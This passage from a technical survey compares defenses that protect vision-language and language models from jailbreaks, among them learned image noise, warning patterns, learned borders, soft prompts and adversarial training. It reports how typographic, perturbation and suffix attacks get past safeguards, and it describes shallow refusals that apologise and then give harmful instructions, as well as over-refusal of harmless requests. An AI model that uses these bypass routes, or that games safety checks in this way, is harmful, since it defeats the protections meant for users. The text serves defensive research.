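| Noise and hand-written sentence | 25.7% |

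The combination of noise and text had the lowest rate. But the strongest noise alone did no better than blurring or compressing the image, neither of which requires optimization, and the weaker noise did worse. A likely explanation is that an optimized attack image depends on precise pixel values, so almost any disturbance weakens it.

The comparison does not test blurring combined with the hand-written sentence. If that also brought the rate down to about 25%, the learned noise would have no advantage. Random noise of the same strength would be another useful comparison. Optimizing the text mattered little once the noise was present. The optimized string beat the hand-written sentence by 11 percentage points without the noise and by half a point with it.

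Results were similar when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 64 levels. The attack success rate fell from 73.7% to 20.0% with noise and the optimized string, and to 31.5% with blurring alone.

On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require general knowledge, accuracy was 82.0% without a defense, 81.8% with noise and the string, and 77.2% with noise and the sentence. MM-Vet tests visual skills such as recognizing objects, reading text and doing arithmetic. Oh and colleagues found little loss on it at noise limits of 16 and 32 and a larger loss at 64. The noise alone matched blurring only at 64. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), who propose a competing defense in *DAVSP*, measured a much larger loss with UniGuard, from 39.24 to 29.87 on the 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5.

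### AsD's written warning in the form of a pattern

UniGuard's search runs the whole vision-language model, but AsD's runs only the image encoder. Li, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Attack as Defense*, used the encoder from CLIP, which is also the one in LLaVA-1.5. Their method has four steps:

1. Make an image of a short written warning that the picture may contain harmful content, and compute its embedding.
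2. Compute the embedding of a second image, which will become the pattern, and measure its distance from the warning's embedding.
3. Change the second image's pixels to reduce that distance, and repeat for 5,000 steps of gradient descent.
4. Resize the finished pattern to cover 25% of the user's image, set its opacity to 70%, and place it at a random position.

The loss in the third step is ‖E(warning) − E(pattern)‖, where E is the encoder. When the loss is small, the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for the pattern as for the written warning, even if a person sees no words in the pattern. Some perturbation attacks use the same procedure with a harmful picture as the target.

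The search compares two complete images, but the deployed pattern covers only a quarter of an image and blends with the pixels beneath it. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 embeddings, one for each small square, so the pattern directly affects roughly 144 of them. The loss does not ensure that those embeddings still resemble the warning after resizing and blending. Including the overlay step in the search would have addressed this.

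AsD also puts a safety instruction before the user's text. Under this instruction, if the image contains an instruction phrase, the model must refuse dangerous or unethical questions and give no details about such activities mentioned in the image. The pattern needs no retraining for each request. A query took about 3 seconds with AsD, compared with 17.8 seconds for ECSO, a defense that converts images to text descriptions.

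### Results on typographic and perturbation attacks

For typographic attacks, Li and colleagues used *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 1,680 questions in 13 categories. Liu and colleagues moved the key phrase from each question into an image and reworded the question to refer to the image. For example, a question about making a bomb becomes a question about making "this product", with the word "bomb" in the image. Each image shows the phrase, a generated picture of the subject, or both, with the phrase in a strip under the picture.

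The perturbation test had 400 cases. Its attack images look harmless but have embeddings close to those of harmful pictures. The typographic figures below are averages over the eight plainly harmful categories, such as fraud and malware.

| Attack on LLaVA-1.5 | No defense | Instruction alone | AsD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 17.1% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Phrase | 56.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Picture and phrase | 56.7% | 30.7% | 12.6% |
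| Perturbation | 89.0% | 53.5% | 47.5% |

AsD reduced attack success from 56.7% to 12.6% on the combined images and from 89.0% to 47.5% on perturbation attacks. The written instruction accounts for much of this, lowering the rate by 26 percentage points on the combined images and 35.5 on perturbation attacks. Adding the pattern lowered the rate by another 18 points on the combined images and 6 on perturbation attacks, or 24 of the 400 cases. The pattern's effect also varied widely across other models.

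In the remaining five categories, which include political lobbying and legal, financial and health advice, the rate on combined images fell only from 95.9% to 73.0%. Many questions in these categories are not malicious, and a provider may want the model to answer some of them, so a high rate is less worrying here than in the other eight categories.

### What the pattern adds to the instruction

Li and colleagues also tested the pattern by itself on a small version of the benchmark, with 168 questions from all 13 categories. That is why the attack success rate without a defense is higher than 56.7% here. The numbers of successful attacks can be calculated from the percentages.

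| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Without the pattern | 75.0% (126 of 168) | 51.2% (86 of 168) |
| With the pattern | 74.4% (125 of 168) | 38.7% (65 of 168) |

Without the written instruction, the pattern reduced the number of successful attacks by one. With the instruction, it reduced the number by 21, or 12.5 percentage points. If the pattern had no effect, two independent runs of 168 questions would differ by at least this much only about 2% of the time. The benefit is therefore probably real, but it depends on the instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that the visual warning amplifies the written one.

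The instruction's exact wording mattered at least as much. Two other versions, apparently tested with the pattern in place, gave an attack success rate of 57.7%, which is worse than the original instruction without any pattern. Only one of them dropped the condition about an instruction phrase in the image, so the original is unlikely to work mainly because the pattern meets that condition. Both dropped the reference to activities mentioned in the image, and that reference may have made the original more effective.

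*Tit-for-Tat* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar defense, which adds trained noise of up to 32 brightness levels to the whole image. On LLaVA-1.5, attacks that combined pictures and phrases succeeded 78.30% of the time without a defense, 67.34% with written instructions alone, 10.46% with the noise alone and 5.22% with both. The noise provided most of the protection, whereas the image component of AsD had almost no effect by itself.

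The difference in training probably explains much of this. Hao and colleagues ran the full vision-language model and trained the noise until the model, when asked to describe the image, produced safety rules such as "Safety takes the highest priority". AsD only matches the encoder's output, and this may have little effect on the language model's response. The two groups also used different judges and written instructions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

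### Meaning or covering

The pattern may help AsD because the model interprets it as a warning, or simply because it obscures harmful content. Li and colleagues favor the first explanation, noting that the pattern covers only a quarter of the image and is partly transparent. In their examples, the model could also describe both the warning and the harmful text when asked about the image. This shows that the warning can remain legible to the model after the resizing and mixing, but not that it causes the refusals.

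The component test provides some evidence against the simplest form of covering, in which the pattern hides the harmful phrase. If this happened often, the model would not know what to give details about, so the pattern should have stopped many attacks without any instruction. The pattern's size also makes this unlikely. If it has the same proportions as the image, it is half as wide and half as high as the image, so it can cover at most half the width of the strip that contains the phrase. Under a pattern at 70% opacity, black letters still differ from a white background by about 77 brightness levels, down from 255, although the pattern's own variation makes them harder to read.

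Covering the image could still have a subtler effect. Liu and colleagues paired harmful written questions with either relevant or irrelevant images, and LLaVA-1.5 complied much more often when the image was relevant. With irrelevant images, it complied with only about 5% of the questions about illegal activities. An overlay makes any image somewhat less relevant to the question. This might not be enough to cause a refusal by itself, but it could be enough when an instruction has already made refusal more likely. A warning could have the same effect, so we can't tell from the interaction between pattern and text which explanation is right.

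For perturbation attacks, disruption is the more likely explanation. When Li and colleagues varied the pattern's size and opacity, size mattered more against these attacks, a result they link to the attacks' sensitivity to being covered. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that blacking out random pixels in an optimized attack patch reduced its success on LLaVA-1.5 to around 5%, even though random black pixels contain no warning. UniGuard's comparison with blurring also supports this explanation.

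Two controls would settle most of the question for AsD. Each would keep the written instruction and replace the optimized pattern with something else of the same size and opacity, also at random positions:

- **An unoptimized patch**, such as random noise. A rate near 38.7% on the small test set would mean that covering explains the benefit, while a rate near 51.2% would mean that the pattern's content matters.
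- **A plainly printed warning.** If this also gave a rate near 38.7%, a provider could use ordinary lettering and skip the 5,000 optimization steps.

Li and colleagues ran neither control, although each would need only 168 more questions. Hao and colleagues also did not test unoptimized noise, but they trained noise on six other sets of safety rules. Attack success ranged from 10.41% to 35.26% with these sets, compared with 5.22% for the chosen one. The written instructions alone had only a small effect, so most of this variation probably came from the noise. This suggests that the content of the training sentences matters, but longer rules worked worse, so some sets may just have been harder to train into an image.

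The closest published control comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put a learned border around the image instead of covering it. LLaVA-1.5 resisted 93% of 100 perturbation attacks with the learned border and 81% with a border of random pixels, using the same written safety prompt. Optimization seems to have contributed about 12 percentage points in that design. This doesn't settle the question for AsD, because a border shrinks the image without hiding any of it.

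### The cost of covering part of every image

AsD lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 23.9, a loss of almost a quarter. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.0%. Li and colleagues describe the decrease as minor, which fits the ScienceQA result better than the MM-Vet one. Some ScienceQA questions come with explanatory text instead of a diagram, so the pattern covers less of the information needed to answer them. In a photograph, the pattern has roughly a one-in-four chance of covering a given small detail.

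These tests used the complete method, so part of the loss may come from the written instruction. Neither UniGuard's nor AsD's tests measured over-refusal directly. A natural test would be an image that mentions drugs or weapons in a harmless context, such as a museum label. Noise spread thinly over the whole image may reduce performance less than a patch does. Hao and colleagues reported that their noise and instructions raised the MM-Vet score from 36.8 to 38.1, but they warned of losses on tasks that depend on tiny objects.

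Whether a defense is worth this drawback depends on how vulnerable the model is without it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, turned 100 plainly worded harmful requests into images of text and gave them to newer models. Without a defense, 6% succeeded on Qwen3-VL-8B and 60% on Pixtral-12B. On Pixtral, a separate classifier that can process images reduced the rate to 2%, while two text-only classifiers left it at about 60%. A classifier does not alter the images it lets through, but the provider has to run a second model, which here had about 7 billion weights.

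## A learned border around the image: DAVSP and Security Tensors

UniGuard's noise and AsD's pattern both alter the picture the model has to interpret. Deep Aligned Visual Safety Prompt (DAVSP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead shrinks the picture and surrounds it with a learned border. Its training acts on the model's activations, much as DRO's does for text prompts. Security Tensors, also from 2025, adds either learned noise to the whole image or a soft prompt. It uses training examples designed to stop the model from reacting to a question's wording alone. Both methods made models refuse many more harmful requests. DAVSP also adds a written safety prompt, which is nearly sufficient by itself on some models, so the border's share of the method's success varies by model.

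### Damaged pictures and shallow refusals

Zhang and colleagues see two faults in additive noise. First, it changes pixels throughout the picture, disturbing the edges, textures and colors that the model uses to recognize things. Second, developers limit the noise to contain this damage, which leaves the search less room to find a pattern that works.

The other fault is the training objective, which in both UniGuard and *Tit-for-Tat* depends only on the wording of the reply. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leads to shallow refusals, where the reply opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions anyway.

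A test that only checks for apologies would count such a reply as safe. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) found that a capable model got favorable results when it was simply instructed to say "I'm sorry" after answering each question. Zhang and colleagues therefore had another model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each reply. Its judgments matched those of the paper's student authors on 96% of 130 replies.

### The border

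The provider shrinks the user's image, centers it on a blank canvas of the original size and fills the margin with learned pixels. If x is the image, δ the learned pixels and m a mask that is 1 in the margin and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

m × δ + Resize(x)

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Zhang and colleagues set the border's width to 30 pixels. In an input of 336 by 336 pixels, the size LLaVA-1.5 uses, the picture keeps 276 by 276 pixels and the border takes about 32.5% of the area.

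This leaves 110,160 numbers to adjust (36,720 pixels in three colors), about a third as many as noise over the whole image. However, each number can take any value from 0 to 255, while UniGuard's noise can change a value by at most 64 levels, even at its loosest setting. The picture loses some detail when it shrinks. For example, lettering 12 pixels high becomes just under 10 pixels high.

The border leaves the picture's pixels unchanged, but it can still affect the features that the model computes for the picture. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 small squares, and its encoder lets every square influence every other. With the border added, 176 squares would contain only border, 324 only picture and 76 some of each.

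### A loss on activations with a stopping point

To train the border, Zhang and colleagues first compute a "harmfulness vector". They take 470 harmful queries that the model consistently refuses and 470 harmless ones, all from VLGuard, a safety dataset of images paired with questions. They average each group's activations at the last input token, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to a length of 1. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they use layer 20, in the middle of the network. A new query with activation h has the projection s = v · h, where v is the harmfulness vector. Because the model already refuses the harmful queries, v may represent the tendency to refuse as much as the recognition of harm.

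The loss uses two margins, μ₊ and μ₋, which are the average projections of the harmful and harmless groups:

max(0, μ₊ − s) for a harmful query

max(0, s − μ₋) for a harmless query

Suppose the margin is 4 for harmful queries and 1 for harmless ones. A query that projects at 2.5 has a loss of 1.5 in either case, because it is 1.5 below the harmful margin and 1.5 above the harmless one. If a new border raises one query of each kind from 2.5 to 4, the harmful query's loss falls to 0 but the harmless query's loss doubles to 3, so the average is still 1.5. If the border instead moves the harmful query to 3.5 and the harmless one to 1.5, both losses fall to 0.5. Training therefore favors borders that separate the two kinds of query.

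Once a query is past its margin, moving it further does not reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues added this limit because the model became much less useful when they pushed the two groups apart without it. DRO's loss for text prompts has no such limit.

The full objective adds the ordinary loss on the desired reply, with a weight of 0.1, so training still depends partly on the reply's wording. Training takes 1,200 steps of projected gradient descent with two queries per step. The examples are 600 harmful queries from MM-SafetyBench and 100 harmless ones from MM-Vet.

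Zhang and colleagues also edited activations directly to test whether the vector affects behavior. On FigStep, a set of 500 queries that present harmful requests as text in images, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 43.0% before the edit. Raising low projections to μ₊ increased this to 70.4%, and lowering high ones to μ₋ reduced it to 38.6%. The vector therefore influences resistance, at least on harmful queries. The test doesn't show whether raising the projection would also make the model refuse harmless queries.

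### Resistance, and the written prompt's share of it

In deployment, DAVSP combines the border with a written safety prompt. Zhang and colleagues used AdaShield-S, a hand-written prompt from earlier work, and also added it to the two noise defenses. The table shows the share of harmful queries that each model resisted, so higher is safer. The MM-SafetyBench results are for images that combine a picture and a phrase.

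| Defense | LLaVA-1.5-13B, MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-13B, FigStep | Qwen2-VL-7B, MM-SafetyBench | Qwen2-VL-7B, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 43.0% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| Written prompt alone | 82.0% | 44.2% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Prompt and UniGuard | 88.7% | 46.8% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Prompt and *Tit-for-Tat* noise | 92.0% | 70.8% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Prompt and DAVSP border | 98.7% | 84.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

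DAVSP had the highest rate in every column. The FigStep result on LLaVA is the most impressive, because the training included no FigStep queries and the border accounts for about 40 points of the 41-point improvement, with the written prompt adding only about 1. On MM-SafetyBench, which supplied the training examples, the prompt and the border contributed about equally.

On Qwen2-VL, the prompt accounted for almost all of the improvement. It raised FigStep resistance by 23 points, and the border added another 2.4, reducing successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 500. The prompt had failed on the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, but it was even more effective on LLaVA-1.5-7B than on Qwen2-VL, raising FigStep resistance from 44.8% to 99.4% without any border. It is unclear why the two LLaVA versions differ so much. The smaller model may refuse almost any question about an image when given this prompt.

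These results also leave open whether the border would work without the prompt. AsD's pattern did almost nothing without its written instruction.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared the same written prompt with UniGuard on GPT-4o in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, counting an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed. FigStep succeeded 9.67% of the time without a defense, 6.33% with UniGuard and 1.27% with the prompt. The prompt also did better on two of the other three attacks. UniGuard did better on CS-DJ, which surrounds the harmful content with distracting images. It reduced the success rate of CS-DJ from 23.00% to 3.53%, while the prompt reduced it to 9.07%. By 2025 some commercial models were hard to jailbreak with FigStep even without an added defense. Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 4.20% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so a learned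 border can do little to improve such models' resistance to this attack.

### Separating the border from the loss

DAVSP changes both where the learned pixels go and how they are trained. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B with neither change, each change alone, and both together. They measured performance in ordinary use with MM-Vet and with LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about varied images.

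| Learned pixels | Training loss | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the picture | Reply only | 85.7% | 59.2% | 32.73 | 55.0 |
| Noise over the picture | Reply and activations | 96.6% | 76.2% | 33.99 | 55.9 |
| Border | Reply only | 88.4% | 67.0% | 37.03 | 61.4 |
| Border | Reply and activations | 98.7% | 84.2% | 39.07 | 63.6 |

The activation loss raised resistance to FigStep by 17 points, whether the learned pixels formed a border or noise. Using a border instead of noise raised it by 8 points with either loss. The border improved performance on ordinary tasks more than the activation loss did, adding 4 to 5 points on MM-Vet and 6 to 8 on LLaVA-Bench.

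This supports the first criticism of additive noise fairly directly. The evidence for the second is less direct, because a higher resistance rate does not show that the activation loss specifically prevented shallow refusals. One could test this by counting the replies that began with an apology and then gave harmful instructions, with and without the activation loss.

### Performance on harmless questions

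Zhang and colleagues compared the complete defenses on three tests of ordinary use. One of these, MME, covers perception and reasoning. All scores are for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Defense | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.24 | 69.8 | 1,818 |
| Written prompt alone | 38.66 | 63.6 | 1,538 |
| Prompt and UniGuard | 29.87 | 49.7 | 1,356 |
| Prompt and *Tit-for-Tat* noise | 37.63 | 56.5 | 1,403 |
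| Prompt and DAVSP border | 39.07 | 63.6 | 1,602 |

DAVSP scored almost the same as the undefended model on MM-Vet, but this is the most favorable of the three comparisons. Zhang and colleagues included 100 of MM-Vet's 218 questions in the border's training data as harmless examples, and tested on the other 118. On the two benchmarks not used in training, DAVSP scored 9% and 12% below the undefended model.

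The written prompt probably causes most of this loss. By itself, it lowered the LLaVA-Bench score to 63.6, the same score as with the border added, and it lowered the MME score more than the full method did. On Qwen2-VL, the LLaVA-Bench score similarly fell from 83.0 to 73.6 with the prompt alone and to 75.2 with both. In these tests, the border therefore seems to add almost nothing to the loss, even though it takes up a third of the input. None of the tests focuses on harmless images that look dangerous.

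A provider can avoid most of the loss by using DAVSP only on suspicious queries. Zhang and colleagues combined it with ECSO, which has the model check its own reply and, if the reply seems unsafe, replaces the image with a text description. When they applied DAVSP only after ECSO flagged a reply, FigStep resistance was 86.8% and the LLaVA-Bench score was 68.3. (The paper labels the LLaVA-Bench column MM-Vet, but its baseline scores match those for LLaVA-Bench.) Applying DAVSP to every image before ECSO raised resistance to 94.2% but lowered the score to 62.6. Selective use depends on ECSO flagging the unsafe reply, and the extra checks take time.

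### Security Tensors

DAVSP tries to strengthen a distinction between harmful and harmless queries that the model already makes internally. Security Tensors starts from evidence that models often fail to make this distinction when the harm is in the image. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* found that training a language model to understand images does not extend its text safety mechanism to images. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for an added input that would activate this mechanism for harmful images.

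A tensor is an array of numbers, and the method offers two kinds. The visual tensor is noise that the provider adds to every image after the software has resized it. The textual tensor is a soft prompt of 100 to 300 vectors, which the provider inserts between the image's embeddings and those of the user's text. In a left-to-right model such as LLaVA-1.5, vectors in this position can respond to the image and then influence how the model processes the question. Li and colleagues trained each kind separately, with the model's weights frozen, on three sets of examples:

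- **Harmful images:** 400 pictures of blood, insulting gestures, guns or pornography, each with a question that is harmless without the picture. The target is one of several refusals.
- **Harmless images with similar questions:** 400 pictures whose questions imitate the wording of the harmful set. The target is the model's original answer.
- **General harmless queries:** 200 ordinary pairs of images and text, again with the original answer as the target.

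The second set is meant to keep the tensor from learning a shortcut. One harmful example pairs a picture of an injury with a question about how to make someone look like that in reality. If all such questions came with harmful images, the tensor could lower its loss by making the model refuse the wording, whatever the picture showed. Li and colleagues therefore included a picture of an airplane with the question "How can you train someone to pilot this in reality?" The wording is nearly the same, so only the picture and the few words that refer to it distinguish the harmless request from the harmful one.

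For harmful examples, the loss is the usual refusal loss. For harmless ones, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tensor shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the tensor changes both to 50%, the divergence is about 0.22.

### What the tensors achieved

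Li and colleagues tested three models on harmful queries from VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench and on 400 ordinary harmless queries.

| Model and defense | Refused harmful queries | Refused harmless queries | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.8% | 0.25% | 51.3 |
| with AdaShield | 75.6% | 37.25% | 43.4 |
| with visual tensor | 84.2% | 7.75% | 47.4 |
| with textual tensor | 81.9% | 0.50% | 50.7 |
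| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% | 0.50% | 45.7 |
| with AdaShield | 57.4% | 29.50% | 40.4 |
| with visual tensor | 64.5% | 5.75% | 43.6 |
| with textual tensor | 65.6% | 1.75% | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% | 0% | 30.9 |
| with AdaShield | 45.3% | 24.25% | 21.6 |
| with visual tensor | 49.5% | 6.25% | 29.4 |
| with textual tensor | 52.0% | 1.50% | 29.7 |

The two kinds of tensor made models refuse harmful queries about equally often, but the textual one caused far fewer refusals of harmless queries. Li and colleagues suggest that the visual tensor does more damage because it alters the image itself, which is also Zhang and colleagues' objection to noise. A provider that can insert embeddings therefore has little reason to prefer the visual version. However, the textual tensor needs many more vectors than DefensiveTokens, which uses five. Llama refused 64.3% of harmful queries with 100 vectors and 81.9%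 with 300.

The AdaShield results are also relevant to DAVSP, which relies on a prompt from the same family. Written prompts of this kind can make a model refuse a quarter or more of ordinary questions. But the two methods' resistance rates are not comparable, because Li and colleagues counted only refusals as successes, while Zhang and colleagues counted any safe reply.

The tensors also worked on categories of images that were not used in training. With the textual tensor, Llama refused an average of 81% of queries in the four training categories and 81% in four others, including privacy and politics. On LLaVA-1.5, the averages were 55% in the training categories and 46% in the others.

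Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the tensors activate the model's existing safety mechanism, and looked for that mechanism in Llama's activations. With text alone, the activations for harmful and harmless queries began to diverge around layer 9 and differed most near layer 20. With harmful images, no clear gap appeared in those layers. Adding either tensor changed the activations for harmful images more than those for harmless ones, and this difference grew over roughly the same layers. The overlap fits their explanation, but two different mechanisms could occupy the same layers. A stronger test would be to disable the text mechanism and check whether the tensors stopped working.

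### Reacting to the wording

When Li and colleagues left out the harmless images with similar questions, the tensors did learn the shortcut. Llama refused more than 90% of the omitted harmless queries. Its refusal rate on general harmless queries rose to 15.0% with the textual tensor and 19.5% with the visual one, and its refusal rate on harmful queries fell below 60%.

Including the set reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues wrote new questions in the same style about pictures of flowers and fruit. With the complete training data, Llama still refused 38.0% of these with the textual tensor and 35.0% with the visual one. LLaVA-1.5 refused 4.5% with the textual tensor and 20.5% with the visual one. The textual tensor's 0.50% over-refusal rate on Llama therefore applies only to questions that do not resemble the harmful training examples.

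Li and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to the wording, but image quality may also contribute. The harmless pictures they paired with similar questions came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged. A tensor could therefore fit all three training sets by making the model refuse this style of question whenever the picture is sharp. That would explain why the model also refused questions about ordinary photographs of fruit. Repeating the training with sharp harmless pictures would test this.

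Retraining a model's weights can teach it the same shortcut. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that some opening words in VLGuard's questions occur mostly with refusals and others mostly with answers. A LLaVA-1.5 model fine-tuned on VLGuard refused nearly all of the dataset's harmful queries, but when they were rephrased to begin with a different word, 29% succeeded on the first attempt and more than half within three. Harmless questions rephrased to begin with a word linked to refusals made the model refuse.

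DAVSP's harmfulness vector also comes from VLGuard. It is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless queries, so it may partly reflect how the questions begin. DAVSP's success on FigStep suggests that the vector also captures something more general. Computing it from harmful and harmless images paired with identical questions would rule out any effect of the questions' wording.

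## Optimized attacks as training data: adversarial training and Snare

Most of the defenses described so far add something to the user's input. In adversarial training, developers instead run the attacker's search themselves and change the model's weights until the inputs it finds no longer work. This is the min-max problem with the weights in place of the defensive input. Each weight change can make old attacks useless and new ones possible, so the search has to continue throughout training. The amount of computation depends largely on whether the attacks consist of tokens, embeddings or pixels. Snare, a method from 2026, also trains the weights, but it is designed to mislead the attacker's search as well as defeat it.

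### Suffixes: R2D2

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) along with their benchmark. A full GCG search took 20 minutes per suffix on a model with 7 billion weights, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them a little at a time. Training ran for 500 rounds:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
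2. Change the weights to make a fixed refusal more probable and the harmful reply less probable, while also training on ordinary conversations.
3. Every 50 rounds, reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Starting a new search for each of the 4,000 sampled prompts would have taken about 1,300 hours on one graphics processor. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

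The table compares the result with Zephyr-7B, a chat model built from the same base model without adversarial training.

| Attack | ASR, Zephyr-7B | ASR with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |

R2D2 blocked nearly all attacks of the kind used in its training, but it barely affected TAP, which rewrites requests in fluent language. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack. RPO followed that approach by including PAIR and a role-play prompt in its search.

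### Embeddings: continuous attacks

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the token search with small changes to the prompt's embeddings. For each harmful request, ten gradient steps shift the embeddings to make a harmful reply more likely. Each shift is limited to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size. The method then updates the model's weights to favor refusal despite the shift. The shifted embeddings need not match any words, so it was unclear whether this training would protect against attacks made of real text.

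Finding one attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate a 299-fold reduction over a whole training run. They assume 2,000 rounds of R2D2, but *HarmBench* describes 500, so the reduction may be smaller.

They tried two training objectives. CAT combines the refusal objective with ordinary conversations, as R2D2 does. CAPO needs no conversation data, because its loss limits how far the model can move from its starting point:

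loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the log odds of refusal over the harmful reply with the attack in place, minus the same log odds for the original model without the attack. If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2. The loss is 4 when h is 0, falls to 0 when h reaches 2, and rises again to 1 when h reaches 3, so training stops rewarding a stronger preference for refusal once h reaches the target.

Protection carried over to text. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all failed against Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, when it was trained with CAPO. These tests used only 40 requests, so the true success rate could still be several percent where none succeeded. PAIR remained effective against two of the models trained with CAT. Running CAPO without the attacks on another model did not improve its robustness,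 which shows that the attacks were necessary.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a side effect of R2D2 that its developers had missed. The trained model refused the request "Tell me a story" but complied when the user asked politely, and polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request. It had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, like those in its training data. Widely used knowledge tests did not reveal this because they usually omit the special tokens that mark a chat message, and the model refused much less without them. Training with CAT or CAPO led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

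Researchers have since extended both methods. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT adds some token attacks to the embedding attacks with a similar running time. Other work from 2025 found that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length could quadruple the length of attack a model withstands. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes a simplified attention model to explain why embedding attacks help against text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to make training even more efficient, and describes other methods that apply the changes to a model's intermediate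 layers.

### Images: the encoder comes first

For images, the inner search is projected gradient descent on the pixels. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used it while training LLaVA-1.5-7B to follow instructions about images. In each round, three gradient steps changed the image by up to 4 brightness levels to make the correct answer less probable. The researchers then updated the connector and the language model to make that answer more probable again, leaving the image encoder unchanged.

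The result depended on whether the model used the ordinary CLIP encoder or a robust one that other researchers had trained on attacked images and their captions from across the web. The caption score below measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Encoder and training | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Question accuracy, clean | Question accuracy, attacked |
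|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP, adversarial training | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6% | under 1% |
| Robust | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust, adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training nearly halved the clean caption score and gave no protection. A likely reason is that the attack had already destroyed much of the information in the encoder's output, so the language model had little to learn from. Replacing the encoder with a robust one provided most of the protection, and adversarial training then added a little more. Updating the robust encoder during this training lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

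The robust encoder also helped against jailbreaks, although its training had not included any. Malik and colleagues paired optimized images with about 1,200 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, the model gave 573 toxic replies with CLIP, 217 with the robust encoder and 196 after adversarial training.

They also tried a defense that needs much less computation, which is to add random noise to each image when the model receives it. With ordinary CLIP, this raised performance on attacked images from near zero to levels comparable with robust models, with little loss of performance on clean images. It worked even when the attacker optimized the image against many noisy copies, but it did not help against a fully informed white-box attacker. The noise appeared to work by disrupting the attack. It raised the similarity between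 the encoder's outputs for attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This fits UniGuard's results, in which simple blurring did as well as the learned noise.

### The cost of changing the weights

Adversarial training usually requires more attack computation than optimizing a defensive string. R2D2 took 128 processor-hours, while RPO's suffix took a few. Embedding attacks greatly reduce this difference, but a developer still has to repeat the training for each new model. A defensive input may also need a new search, but that search does not change the model.

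Side effects are harder to contain when they are in the weights. If training makes a model refuse requests worded as commands, every application built on it has the same problem. Developers can leave out DefensiveTokens, but they can't remove a change that the provider has merged into the weights. The provider can avoid this by keeping the changes in a separate set of LoRA weights (an adapter) and running the model with or without it. But if the provider publishes the model and the adapter separately, an attacker who downloads them can also run the model without the adapter.

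### How Snare builds its traps

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) use such an adapter in *Snare* to influence where an attacker's search for a suffix ends. They want the search either to fail or to produce a suffix the provider can recognize, an aim they summarize as "fail safely or succeed loudly".

The traps are 100 tokens that rarely occur in normal prompts. For example, the tokenizers of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 have separate tokens for "String" with and without a leading space, and the version without the space is much rarer. In training, Snare appends a random suffix to a harmful question, then makes a copy in which a trap token replaces one token of the suffix.

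Let P be the attacker's loss with the plain suffix, which is minus the log probability of a harmful opening. Let T be the same loss with the trap suffix, and N the loss for a harmless reply that is not a refusal, also with the trap suffix. Three of Snare's training terms are:

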